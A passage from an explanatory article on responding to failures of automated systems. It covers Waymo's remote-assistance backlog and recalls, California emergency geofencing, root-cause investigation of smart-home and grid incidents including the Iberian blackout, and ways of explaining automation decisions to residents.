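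The delay continues after the surge ends. If requests fall to 60 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes an hour to clear. Acting early makes a large difference, because after five minutes only 200 requests are waiting and the delay is two and a half minutes. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

The model overestimates the queue for a smaller fleet because a waiting car sends no new requests. For example, 800 cars might send 120 requests a minute when all are driving. Once 267 are waiting, the other 533 send only 80 requests a minute, which the staff can handle. The queue stops growing and the wait settles at about 3.3 minutes, but a third of the fleet is standing still at any moment. With half the staff, 533 cars would be waiting at any moment, each for about 13 minutes.

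Hiring enough staff for the worst day is expensive, since most of them would have little to do on ordinary days. Waymo has chosen to reduce the number of requests instead. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there can cross dark traffic signals without asking for confirmation. In the model, halving the requests to 60 a minute prevents the queue.

The drawback is that the software loses a human check in cases where it was uncertain. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, which is some evidence that they can manage without it. But the company doesn't say how many of those crossings had human confirmation, so the total isn't enough to judge how safe the cars are on their own.

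The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If one request in 50 comes from a car blocking an emergency crew, staff who take those 2.4 requests a minute first could answer them immediately, even with 1,200 others waiting. Waymo told the city that it has introduced a kind of triage for operational problems.

Robotaxis also blocked one another during the blackout. In a line of stuck cars, the second can't move until the first does. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School points out that staff may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

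### Restriction as an interim remedy

In the blackout, Waymo's cars could mostly do the task but had to wait for permission. In two US safety recalls in 2026, the driving software itself was at fault, and Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a repair. Such a recall needn't involve a garage visit, because Waymo owns the cars and can change their software and maps itself.

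On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed the car and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving on fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. On 24 April, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

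Those dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In that version, dated 6 May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy. In a letter dated 11 May and headed *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked for an amended report describing that remedy. Neither document shows that the final remedy had shipped.

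The restriction may also have been too narrow. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The freeway recall took longer, and the problem recurred after a first fix. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

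In the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July, Waymo reports that it began installing the final software on 16 June and had it on all driverless vehicles by 29 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows a car that may already be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but public freeway rides took longer to return. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported on 30 July that they were restarting in Phoenix, with other cities to follow.

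Waymo cars entered closed lanes again after the remedy shipped. On 5 November, three drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then halted freeway service in its other US markets.

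Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 19 November it also filed a recall over how its cars respond to police hand signals, but it had completed that software update on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

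| Fault | Interim restriction | Final remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into floods on fast roads | From 20 April 2026, by weather and location | In development on 11 May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | After the April events, and again from 19 May | On all driverless vehicles by 29 June, but further incursions in November |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | California ban from 11 November, then a halt across the US | In development on 20 November |

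A narrow restriction works only if the operator knows what triggers the fault. Waymo's April measures dealt with missed closure signs on ramps. In May, cars entered through gaps between cones, partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Better information about ramp closures would not reliably prevent that. A ban on all freeway driving works even if the operator doesn't know the trigger, so it is safer while the cause is uncertain, though it reduces service more.

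Lifting a restriction is a separate decision that needs its own evidence. The California DMV will keep the November ban until Waymo shows that its corrective action works, including that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The date a fix was installed isn't evidence that it works, as the June remedy made clear and the investigation into Waymo's earlier school-bus recall also suggests.

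### When to stop

An operator that doesn't know the cause of a fault has reason to stop the service early, because it can't tell how much harm the fault could do, and some physical harm is permanent. Waiting can also make stopping harder. A car can find a place to park while traffic is moving, but not once it is stuck in a jam. Much of the risk falls on people who never chose to use the service, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

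The argument for keeping the service running is that people depend on it, perhaps most of all in an emergency. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at dark traffic signals for several hours, so a shutdown at noon would have left passengers without rides for little benefit that afternoon. A sudden stop is also dangerous if cars halt in traffic or all head for the depot at once. For this reason, Waymo had its cars park and then brought them back in waves.

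If a robotaxi service is suspended, its passengers may also switch to a more dangerous form of transport. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that figure still holds while the fault is present, stopping the service could cause more injuries than it prevents. But the figure is an average over the company's driverless miles, most of them in ordinary conditions, so it is weak evidence of how safe a car is when it fails to recognise a construction zone. It also excludes any harm from delaying an ambulance. The argument for continuing is therefore strongest when the fault is confined to a few known conditions that the operator can avoid.

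The operator can also stop service in stages. Waymo could have closed the blacked-out area to new trips at 3 PM, when it was already bringing cars in, and let passengers finish their journeys. It would have lost some rides but had fewer cars on the streets at 5 PM. The company knew less at the time than it did afterwards, but refusing new trips does little harm and is easy to reverse, so even weak evidence would have justified it.

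If an operator sets a threshold for restricting service in advance, staff don't have to debate the decision during an incident. For example, the operator might close an area to new trips whenever the wait for remote assistance exceeds two minutes. In the model of the large fleet, the wait grows by half a minute every minute, so this rule would take effect after four minutes, with 160 requests in the queue.

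### Emergency geofencing in California

Emergency officials at the scene sometimes know about a danger before the operator does. Under AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, an emergency response official can send a robotaxi company an emergency geofencing message that marks out an area. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. This power began on 1 July 2026, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters.

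The DMV adopted matching regulations on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the emergency provisions as in force since 1 July. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the main duties:

- Cars inside the area must leave, and no others may enter while the incident lasts.
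- The company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.
- Crews must have access to a manual override.
- A company whose cars violate the area may face permit restrictions or suspension.

The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it. The freeway ban in November restricted Waymo by location.

The company has two minutes to instruct its cars, but the cars may take longer to leave. A car at 25 mph covers about 1.3 km in that time, so a car well outside a small zone when the official sends the message could enter it before the company has to act. The company can shorten this delay by passing messages to its cars automatically.

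Geofencing could have helped with part of what went wrong in December 2025 by keeping more cars away from the two fires. A fire official later told the city that, during the blackout, a Waymo car was inside an area that cars were supposed to avoid, and a firefighter had to deal with it in person. A geofence can't move a car that is waiting for an answer from remote staff, so the override matters. According to the text on FindLaw, the law describes it as a system that lets police and firefighters immobilise or move the car.

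During a blackout across a third of the city, a single large geofence could have made the queue worse, because hundreds of cars would have had to leave through dark intersections and some would have sent new requests on the way. An official who wants to clear a large area may do better to close it in parts or have the cars park where they are.

The new powers had an early test on 4 July 2026, three days after they took effect, when heavy congestion followed the San Francisco fireworks. Disabled Waymo cars probably contributed, according to SFist, and Mayor Daniel Lurie asked state regulators for further rules on large events and emergencies. The DMV's summary of the current rules includes licensing and training standards for remote staff but no minimum number of staff per car.

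## Finding the cause

Once the residents are safe, investigators can work out why the automation went wrong. They save the records, put the events in order, list the possible causes and test each one, often by replaying the incident with one factor changed.

### Saving the records

Some evidence disappears within hours. A controller loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, and many devices overwrite their oldest log entries once their storage is full. Suppose the heating controller in the block of flats keeps 10,000 entries and writes one per flat per minute. With ten flats, the log fills in just under 17 hours. If the flats go cold early on Saturday and an engineer arrives on Monday, the controller will already have overwritten that night's entries. A fault can fill the log faster, because a device that loses its connection may log every failed attempt to reconnect.

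Investigators copy the logs, the software version, the valve settings and the list of recent logins before anyone restarts or updates the controller. This can delay restoring the heating, and the tenants' warmth comes first. The operator can often do both by running the heating on plain thermostats while the controller stays powered but disconnected.

A complete log can still be wrong about what happened. An entry such as "valve 3 open" may mean only that the controller sent the command, not that the valve moved. The temperature of the pipe behind the valve is better evidence of whether it opened. The log will also contain false values if a sensor was faulty or an intruder forged its readings.

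### Putting events in order

Each device timestamps its log entries with its own clock, and the clocks rarely agree. Suppose the heating controller's log shows a command to close a valve, stamped 02:14:10, but the gateway that collects the valve's signals logged the closing at 02:13:20. The valve seems to have closed 50 seconds before the command, as if someone had turned it by hand.

To check, investigators look for an event that both devices recorded. A brief power dip appears in the controller's log at 01:00:00 and in the gateway's at 00:58:50, so the gateway's clock is 70 seconds behind. The valve actually closed at 02:14:30, 20 seconds after the command, so investigators no longer have any reason to suspect a visitor.

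One shared event is enough for a single night but not for a long record, because clocks drift. A clock that loses two seconds a day is 14 seconds out after a week. Even after correction, if each time could still be wrong by five seconds, the order of two events less than ten seconds apart is uncertain.

### Listing and testing possible causes

A good list of candidate causes states what each one would have left in the records. For the cold flats, it might look like this:

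| Possible cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Bug in last week's update | The two flats' valves stop receiving "open" commands on the day of the update |
| Averaging rule | The two valves stay nearly closed whenever the other flats are warm, before and after the update |
| Cold north wind | The valves are open and the radiators hot, but the flats still cool |
| Intruder | A login from the former installer's account, then readings stuck at 19 °C |

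Of the possible causes, only wind leaves the radiators hot, so their temperature is a quick first check. The main danger at this stage is stopping at the first cause that fits. For example, an old login in the records doesn't prove that the intruder touched the valves.

In a replay, investigators feed the recorded inputs into a copy of the controller and a model of the building. They first run it unchanged. If the simulated flats don't cool to 14 °C, the model lacks something important and later runs will be weak evidence. They then change one factor at a time. If the flats still go cold under last month's software, the update probably didn't cause the problem. If they stay warm once the controller has a minimum temperature for each flat, the averaging rule contributed.

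One weakness of changing one factor at a time is that it doesn't show how much of the blame belongs to each cause. The flats might also stay warm if the investigators keep the averaging rule but replay a milder night, which would mean that the rule and the frost were both necessary.

The other weakness is more serious, because it can lead investigators to rule out a real cause. Suppose a bug kept the valves shut and the radiators were also too small to keep the flats warm in the wind. Fixing only the bug leaves the flats cold, and so does only fitting larger radiators. Investigators who test each change separately could wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered. They can catch this by testing changes in combination, but the work grows quickly, since four factors that are each present or absent give 16 combinations.

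### Three sensible rules and an unlocked door

Sometimes there is no faulty part to find. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe an apartment with three automation rules:

- "Robot Vacuum Daily Run" starts the vacuum cleaner on a schedule.
- "Entrance Presence" marks someone as present when the motion sensor in the entrance detects movement.
- "Unlock on Presence" unlocks the front door when someone is marked as present during the day.

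Each rule is reasonable by itself. One day the schedule starts the vacuum while everyone is out, and the vacuum drives through the entrance hall. The motion sensor detects it, so the presence rule marks someone as present. Because it is daytime and someone is marked as present, the door rule unlocks the front door of an empty apartment.

The vacuum sets off the motion sensor as it moves. An investigator who only reads the rules will miss this physical connection, because the vacuum rule mentions neither the sensor nor the door. The logs would show the vacuum starting, then movement, presence and the unlocked door, but they would show the same sequence if a burglar had happened to enter the hall during cleaning. Running the vacuum again in the empty apartment, and then once more with the hall blocked off, would distinguish the two explanations.

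Marghalani and colleagues put such physical links into a knowledge graph, a map of devices, rules and physical conditions with arrows showing what affects what. If an arrow connects the running vacuum to the motion sensor, software can trace the path from the cleaning schedule to the door. The path is also an explanation that a resident can check against the real apartment.

They distinguish three kinds of conflict. In a logical conflict, two rules give the same device opposite commands, such as turning on the air conditioning and shutting it off to save energy. In a semantic conflict, one rule changes a physical quantity that triggers another, as in the earlier case of the heater and the window. A physical conflict, like the vacuum's, arises from how devices are placed or wired. For example, a rule that switches off a smart plug at night also cuts power to a security camera plugged into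 it.

On a test set of 203 rules in 70 apartments, a language model identified conflicts with an F1 score of 0.59 without the graph, 0.79 with the graph, and 0.95 with the graph and a few worked examples. This was a controlled test, and the graph helps only if it includes the right links. If nobody has recorded that the vacuum crosses the hall, the software can't follow that path.

The example also shows why finding the causes doesn't determine what to change. Rescheduling the vacuum, moving the sensor or deleting the door rule would have kept the door locked that day. The choice among them depends on what the residents want. Some tools now try to make this choice automatically.

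### How often home users get stuck on debugging

At home, the person who investigates a problem is usually the one who wrote the rules. In *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, Anik, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied questions on the forum of Home Assistant, a free home automation platform whose users can write rules as text files. They collected 438 discussions about automation from March to August 2022 and kept the 190 that included the user's file and an accepted answer with a concrete solution.

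Of these discussions, 129 (68 per cent) were about debugging a rule that didn't work. Another 52 were about how to write a rule, and 9 were about how to improve one that already worked. Many of the faults were small, such as missing quotation marks, wrong indentation or the wrong type of trigger.

The percentage is a share of forum questions, not of households, and people whose rules work have little reason to post. The sample also excluded questions without an accepted answer, which probably involve some of the hardest faults.

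Software gave these users little help. Anik and colleagues tried six publicly available checking tools on the faulty files. The tools detected at most 14 of the debugging problems, about 11 per cent, and fixed none. Tools that check whether a file is valid can't be expected to find a rule that is valid but does the wrong thing, so they would report nothing in the three-rule apartment.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

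At 12:33 that day, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost electricity. Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about four the next morning.

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The panel worked in two phases, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. It published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report on the causes on 20 March 2026. Agreeing on the sequence of events first makes it harder to adjust the timeline to fit a theory. The panel's leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout didn't affect, although the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators also had members on it.

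The collapse began with high voltage. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Some Spanish generators were absorbing it, so when they disconnected, the grid lost that absorption as well as their electricity. The voltage rose further, which disconnected more generators.

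Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the 472-page final report in detail. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two periods of power oscillations. Operators damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. At 12:33:16, the grid lost another 727 MW when plants near Badajoz disconnected, and within the next two seconds it lost a further 928 MW from wind and solar plants across five provinces. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe.

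### The cause tree

The panel presented its findings as a root cause tree, a diagram that links the collapse to the conditions behind it. ENTSO-E's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), includes a simplified version, which has no single root. The main branches appear below with the panel's recommendations, as Power Magazine lists them.

| Contributing factor | What happened | Recommendation |
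|---|---|---|
| Narrow voltage margin | Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, and some generators could disconnect at 435 kV | Keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kV |
| Renewables with a fixed power factor | Their absorption of reactive power fell whenever their output fell | Make them respond to voltage |
| Weak support from conventional generators | Several failed to supply the required reactive power for enough of the time | Keep enough reactive power available and visible to operators |
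| Manual shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) | About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest | Switch them automatically |
| Unsuitable protection settings | Some plants disconnected below the required voltage or without the delay that would let a brief spike pass | Check the settings against the grid's needs |

The fixed power factor made ordinary changes in output harmful. Suppose a solar plant generates 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar (megavars, the unit of reactive power). If its output falls to 60 MW, it absorbs only 12 Mvar, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs more absorption. At that hypothetical ratio, the 500 MW reduction after 12:32 would have reduced absorption by 100 Mvar.

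Press accounts differ on the number of recommendations in the ENTSO-E report on the Iberian blackout. Power Magazine lists 23, of which 13 address root causes and 10 are broader improvements. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* gives the same totals, but pv magazine reports 22 and Digital Substation 21. Leaving out the two that amend recommendations from an earlier investigation would explain the count of 21, but not 22.

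### Why load shedding could not stop it

Automatic load shedding cuts off some customers when the grid's frequency falls, because falling frequency means demand exceeds generation. It activated in both Spain and Portugal between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that it performed as the rules required.

But load shedding was designed for a shortage of generation, and here generators were disconnecting because the voltage was too high. Cutting off customers did not lower the voltage, and it can raise it, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that load shedding sometimes worsens overvoltage, but it says this as a general point, not as a finding about that day. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and supplied much of its data, so its criticism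 of how the grid was run should be read with some caution.

The panel also used simulations to test what would have prevented the collapse. More reactive power in reserve could have stopped the cascade, but more inertia, the spinning mass in generators that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia, an explanation that UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects. A grid operator that acted on that explanation could have spent heavily on the wrong remedy.

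### The trips that stayed unexplained

The panel never found the cause of some disconnections. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as blaming missing fault recordings. The plants' owners told the panel they had none. The local grid companies also had no production figures for generators below 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered combined data, which at least showed that rooftop systems disconnected as the voltage rose.

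The exact order of events was also hard to establish, because many happened within a very short time and some records were not timed accurately enough. Two of the disconnections near Badajoz were 0.36 seconds apart. If two clocks could each be wrong by 0.2 seconds, their records could not reliably show which disconnection came first.

Investigators can mistake an effect for a cause even when a voltage reading is accurate. Modern Power Systems, which summarised the October report, describes a reading of 435.4 kV at the moment a line near Badajoz disconnected. This reading doesn't establish that high voltage caused the trip, because grid sensors calculate each value from a short stretch of the signal, which may already include the effect of the lost generation.

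Investigators could have made the opposite mistake with the Granada transformer. Its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, within the normal range, when it disconnected, but the overvoltage relay was on the 220 kV side. Anyone who checked only the 400 kV side would have wrongly ruled out overvoltage.

These gaps limit what the panel could say about individual plants, but they don't undermine the broad explanation, which rests on many measurements and on simulations. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain calls the report technically sound but not definitive in every detail. The panel assigned no legal liability.

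Getting better records would have required action before the blackout. The panel recommends a permanent data-sharing arrangement, so that investigators don't have to negotiate for data after each incident, and the ability to deliver standard records within 24 hours. It also recommends that grid operators investigate unexpected generator trips on ordinary days. EPRI reports that overvoltage had often disconnected generators and customers in Spain before the blackout, so there were smaller events to learn from.

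### Investigating every relay fault in North America

North American grid companies already have to investigate small faults in protection systems, the relays and related equipment that signal circuit breakers to open. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) requires this in PRC-004, one of its mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid.

A misoperation occurs when this protection fails to work as intended. NERC's definition covers protection that fails to trip, trips too slowly or trips unnecessarily, and it separates cases during an electrical fault from other cases. An unnecessary trip counts even if no customer loses power.

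Under version 6 of the standard, the owner of a breaker that has opened generally has 120 days to determine whether its own protection equipment misoperated. If it did but the cause is unclear, the owner must investigate further at least once every two full calendar quarters until it finds the cause or declares that it can't.

Once it identifies a cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective action plan and to consider whether its other equipment needs the same correction. It may instead explain why corrective action is beyond its control or would not make the grid more reliable. It must carry out any plan it writes.

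These deadlines would be far too long for a heating failure in January or a robotaxi that enters closed lanes. But a housing association could use the same structure with a few days instead of 120. Allowing a team to declare that it found no cause is also sensible, because a team that must name a cause may settle for a convenient one.

ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that NERC divides the number of misoperations by the total number of protection system operations. The rates vary between regions:

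- In the western grid, the 2024 rate was 4.55 per cent, the lowest in five years, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). In the last quarter of 2025, WECC counted 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations, or 4.3 per cent.
- In its own region, around the Great Lakes and the Mid-Atlantic, ReliabilityFirst reports 133 misoperations among 1,843 operations in 2024, or 7.22 per cent. The rate had been above 11 per cent from 2016 to 2019.
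- In the region of the Midwest Reliability Organization, the rate was nearly 6 per cent in 2024, with a similar figure projected for 2025, according to Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*.

The leading causes also differ. Incorrect settings caused 41 per cent of the western misoperations in 2024, and relay failures or malfunctions caused 14 per cent. In ReliabilityFirst's region, relay failure was the most common cause, with 29 of the 133 cases. The repair depends on the cause, because a new relay with the same incorrect settings will misoperate again.

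The misoperation rate can fall even when protection hasn't improved. Storms cause many faults that relays clear correctly, which increases the total number of operations. If the 53 western misoperations had occurred in a stormy quarter with 2,000 operations, the rate would have been 2.7 per cent. The number of misoperations is therefore worth checking alongside the rate.

### Replaying a neural network's decision

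An engineer can read a relay's settings and see why it tripped. A neural network's decision comes from a very large number of numerical weights, and reading them doesn't normally reveal a rule, but replay can still show which inputs affected the decision.

Replaying the event requires the exact version of the network, the inputs as the network received them, and anything it had stored from earlier moments. If a vendor runs the network on its own servers and has since replaced that version, the operator may not be able to replay the event. As with the heating controller, investigators should first check that an unchanged replay gives the original decision.

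Suppose a robotaxi drove between traffic cones into a closed lane. Investigators can edit the recorded images to make the cones brighter and rerun the network on them. If the car now plans to stop, the dimness of the cones probably contributed. If the same change works in hundreds of other recordings, the engineers have found a weakness they can test for in the next version.

This doesn't prove that the network follows a rule about cones. Removing a lorry from the images might also make the car stop, and the network could be reacting to a flaw in the editing instead of to the brighter cones. The recording also stops being useful as soon as the car takes a different path, because the cameras never filmed the road from there. After that, investigators need a simulator, which can only estimate how other drivers would have reacted.

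Some systems include randomness, so the same inputs can lead to different decisions, and one correct replay is weak evidence that the system works properly. If a system makes the wrong decision in 2 per cent of runs, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) that 50 replays will all be correct. Investigators would need 149 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once, and those replays would test only that one set of inputs.

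## Explaining the incident to the people affected

A cause tree helps the engineers who will repair the controller, but the tenants of the two cold flats need a different explanation, one that starts with whether to stay there tonight.

### What residents ask

Residents mostly ask what happened, why, whether they are safe, whether it will happen again and what they can change. The table gives invented answers for the cold flats, assuming the averaging rule was the cause.

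| Question | Message at 3 a.m. | Message a week later |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Your flat has fallen to 14 °C | Your flat was below 16 °C for five hours |
| Why? | We don't know yet | The controller aimed for an average across the block, so eight warm flats hid two cold ones |
| Am I safe? | The caretaker will bring a heater by 4 a.m. Call this number if anyone at home is ill, elderly or very young | Yes. Plain thermostats have kept every flat above 18 °C since that night |
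| Will it happen again? | It could, so we have switched the block to plain thermostats | The controller stays off until it has a minimum temperature for each flat |
| What can I change? | Keep windows and inside doors shut | You can set your own thermostat and claim the cost of running the heater |

The first message is useful even without the cause. Guessing early is risky, because tenants who hear "a software glitch" on Saturday and "an intruder" on Tuesday have less reason to believe the next message. It is better to say that the cause is unknown and when the next update will come.

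If an operator explains everything its automation does, residents will stop reading. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) argues that the need for an explanation grows with the complexity and cost of an action, and shrinks as people see the action more often. On that basis, the operator should explain why two flats are cold in January without being asked, but needs to explain only once why a radiator turns off at eleven every night.

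### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose the heating in a flat should start at 17:00, but another rule keeps the radiators off while the window sensor reads "open". The tenant comes home at 18:00 to a cold room. The system could explain this in three ways:

- **Factual:** "The heating is off because the bedroom window sensor has read 'open' since 14:05."
- **Contrastive:** "The heating is off rather than on because the open-window rule takes priority over the 17:00 schedule."
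- **Counterfactual:** "If the window sensor had read 'closed' at 17:00, the heating would have started."

The factual version describes the sensor's reading, so the tenant can check the cause. If the window is shut, the sensor has failed and she can report it. In that case, a message saying "The window was open" would be false. The contrastive version corrects her expectation that the schedule always takes priority, and the counterfactual version shows her something she can do.

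None of the three shows whether the rule is good. In the block with the averaging rule, a true counterfactual would be "If your neighbours' flats had been cooler, your radiator valve would have opened." That makes the neighbours seem responsible for a rule that only the housing association can change. The tenant should instead hear that the controller had no minimum temperature for her flat.

### How SmartEx builds an explanation

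A home automation hub already stores most of the data needed for a factual explanation. *SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that turns the hub's rules and logs into sentences. In the paper's example, Bob, an office worker, has written a rule that mutes the kitchen TV whenever a meeting takes place nearby. When his colleague Alice tries to play music at lunch, the TV keeps muting itself. On another day, a visitor named Dana hears it go silent.

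SmartEx works in six steps:

1. Someone asks for an explanation by voice, by scanning a tag or on a dashboard.
2. The program loads the rules and the recent log.
3. It picks out every rule that could have muted the TV.
4. It looks for the one whose conditions were true and whose other actions, if any, happened at the same moment.
5. It adds the text of the rule and the name of the person who wrote it.
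6. It decides how much of this to show and fills in a sentence template.

For the last step, the program has four versions of the explanation. The full version contains everything, one gives only the triggering facts, one gives only the rule, and the shortest identifies only whose rule has fired. The program chooses a version based on what the user is doing, how often it has explained the same event to them in the past three months, their technical knowledge and their role. Bob gets only the facts because he already knows the rule. Alice gets the full version. Dana, as a guest, learns only that a rule Bob set up has just fired.

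The published selection rules, followed literally, would give Dana a different answer. The criterion for the user's role comes last, and any criterion that would leave no version to show is skipped. When someone asks about an event for the first time, an earlier criterion removes the short version. The guest criterion would then leave no version to show, so it is skipped and Dana gets a detailed explanation. The published table simplifies the software's rules, so the software may behave differently. An operator that copies the design should still apply privacy limits first and never let another criterion cancel them.

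SmartEx also explains only events caused by rules, so if someone muted the TV with the remote control, it finds no cause. It assumes that rules never conflict. It also traces events no further than the rule that fired, so in the apartment with the robot vacuum, it could trace the unlocked door to "someone is present" but not to the vacuum. Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues tested the prototype in their own laboratory and left user studies for later.

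### How *From Facts to Foils* builds a counterfactual

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) extends SmartEx to produce counterfactual explanations. The paper calls the actual outcome the fact and the outcome the user expected the foil. It defines a counterfactual explanation as one that contains "the minimal change to explanation constructs" that would have produced one specific foil instead of the fact. Explanation constructs are the rules, device states, events and other information that the system can draw on.

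It finds candidates by collecting the rules that would produce the foil and the rules that prevent it. Each rule has a priority, and the active rule with the highest priority takes effect.

| What happened | What would have produced the foil |
|---|---|
| No rule for the foil was active, and no rule opposed it | Activate a rule for the foil |
| A rule for the foil was active, but a higher-priority rule overrode it | Deactivate every higher-priority rule that opposes it |
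| No rule for the foil was active, and at least one rule opposed it | Deactivate the opposing rules and activate one for the foil |

The middle row covers the cold room with the open window. The 17:00 schedule was active, but the window rule had priority over it, so the program looks for a condition of the window rule that it can make false. It also checks for indirect ways to do this, such as another rule that would close the window.

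The program then drops changes that nobody can make, such as different weather, and prefers those that the user can make directly. It rejects any candidate with more than three changes and ranks the rest by four measures:

- the number of changes
- how recently the changed states last held
- how many other things in the home would change as a result
- how unusual the states are, since people tend to look for an abnormal event to undo

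A standard method called TOPSIS combines the four measures into one score for each candidate, *d*⁻ / (*d*⁺ + *d*⁻), where *d*⁺ is its distance from an imaginary best candidate and *d*⁻ is its distance from an imaginary worst one.

Suppose closing the window takes one change and would affect one other device, and the window was last closed four hours ago. The alternative takes two changes, would affect three devices and last held three hours ago. If both are equally usual and every measure has equal weight, *d*⁺ for the window is 0.20 and *d*⁻ is 0.77. The window scores 0.79 and the alternative 0.21, so the tenant receives the explanation about the window.

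The paper's worked example contains an error. Alice enters her living room in the evening and is surprised to find the lamp on. One rule turns it on after 5 p.m. (priority 4), another turns it on after sunset (priority 2), and a third turns it off when the room is empty (priority 3). The program's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. But one of the "on" rules outranks the empty-room rule whether higher or lower numbers take precedence, so the lamp would have stayed on. The explanation would not help Alice anyway, since she wants to be in the room. An operator could catch such errors by replaying the event with the proposed change before anyone reads the explanation.

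### What user studies have found

Research on "why" and "why not" explanations for this kind of system goes back to *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), by Lim, Dey and Avrahami. They showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated explanations, then tested how well the participants understood it. Explanations of why the system did something improved both understanding and trust, but explanations of why it did not do something else led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately.

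Trapp and colleagues measured people's preferences for different explanations. They recruited 17 people through personal contacts and interviewed each for 15 minutes. Every participant saw six illustrated scenes in which an automated home or office did something confusing. After each scene, they ranked a causal (factual) explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

Participants did not clearly prefer either causal or counterfactual explanations. They ranked the causal explanation first slightly more often, but they also ranked it last more often. They rated its language much higher (4.24 on average, compared with 2.94) but its content slightly lower (3.53, compared with 3.65). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation and could make the suggested change.

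This evidence is thin because the 102 rankings come from only 17 people, and a difference of 0.12 in the content ratings could easily be chance. None of the participants was cold or had to fix anything. A better test would follow Lim, Dey and Avrahami and check whether people can predict what the system will do next, or get the heating back on.

One scene does show a weakness of causal explanations. A speaker stayed off, and the causal explanation was that no rule had run, which is true of almost anything that fails to happen. The counterfactual explanation was more informative because it named the meeting that kept the speaker off. The same problem can arise when heating fails to start. A message could combine both kinds of explanation: "The heating is off because the window sensor reads 'open'. Close the window and it will start." The study did not test such messages, but they keep the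 simple wording and add what the person can do.

### Privacy in shared homes

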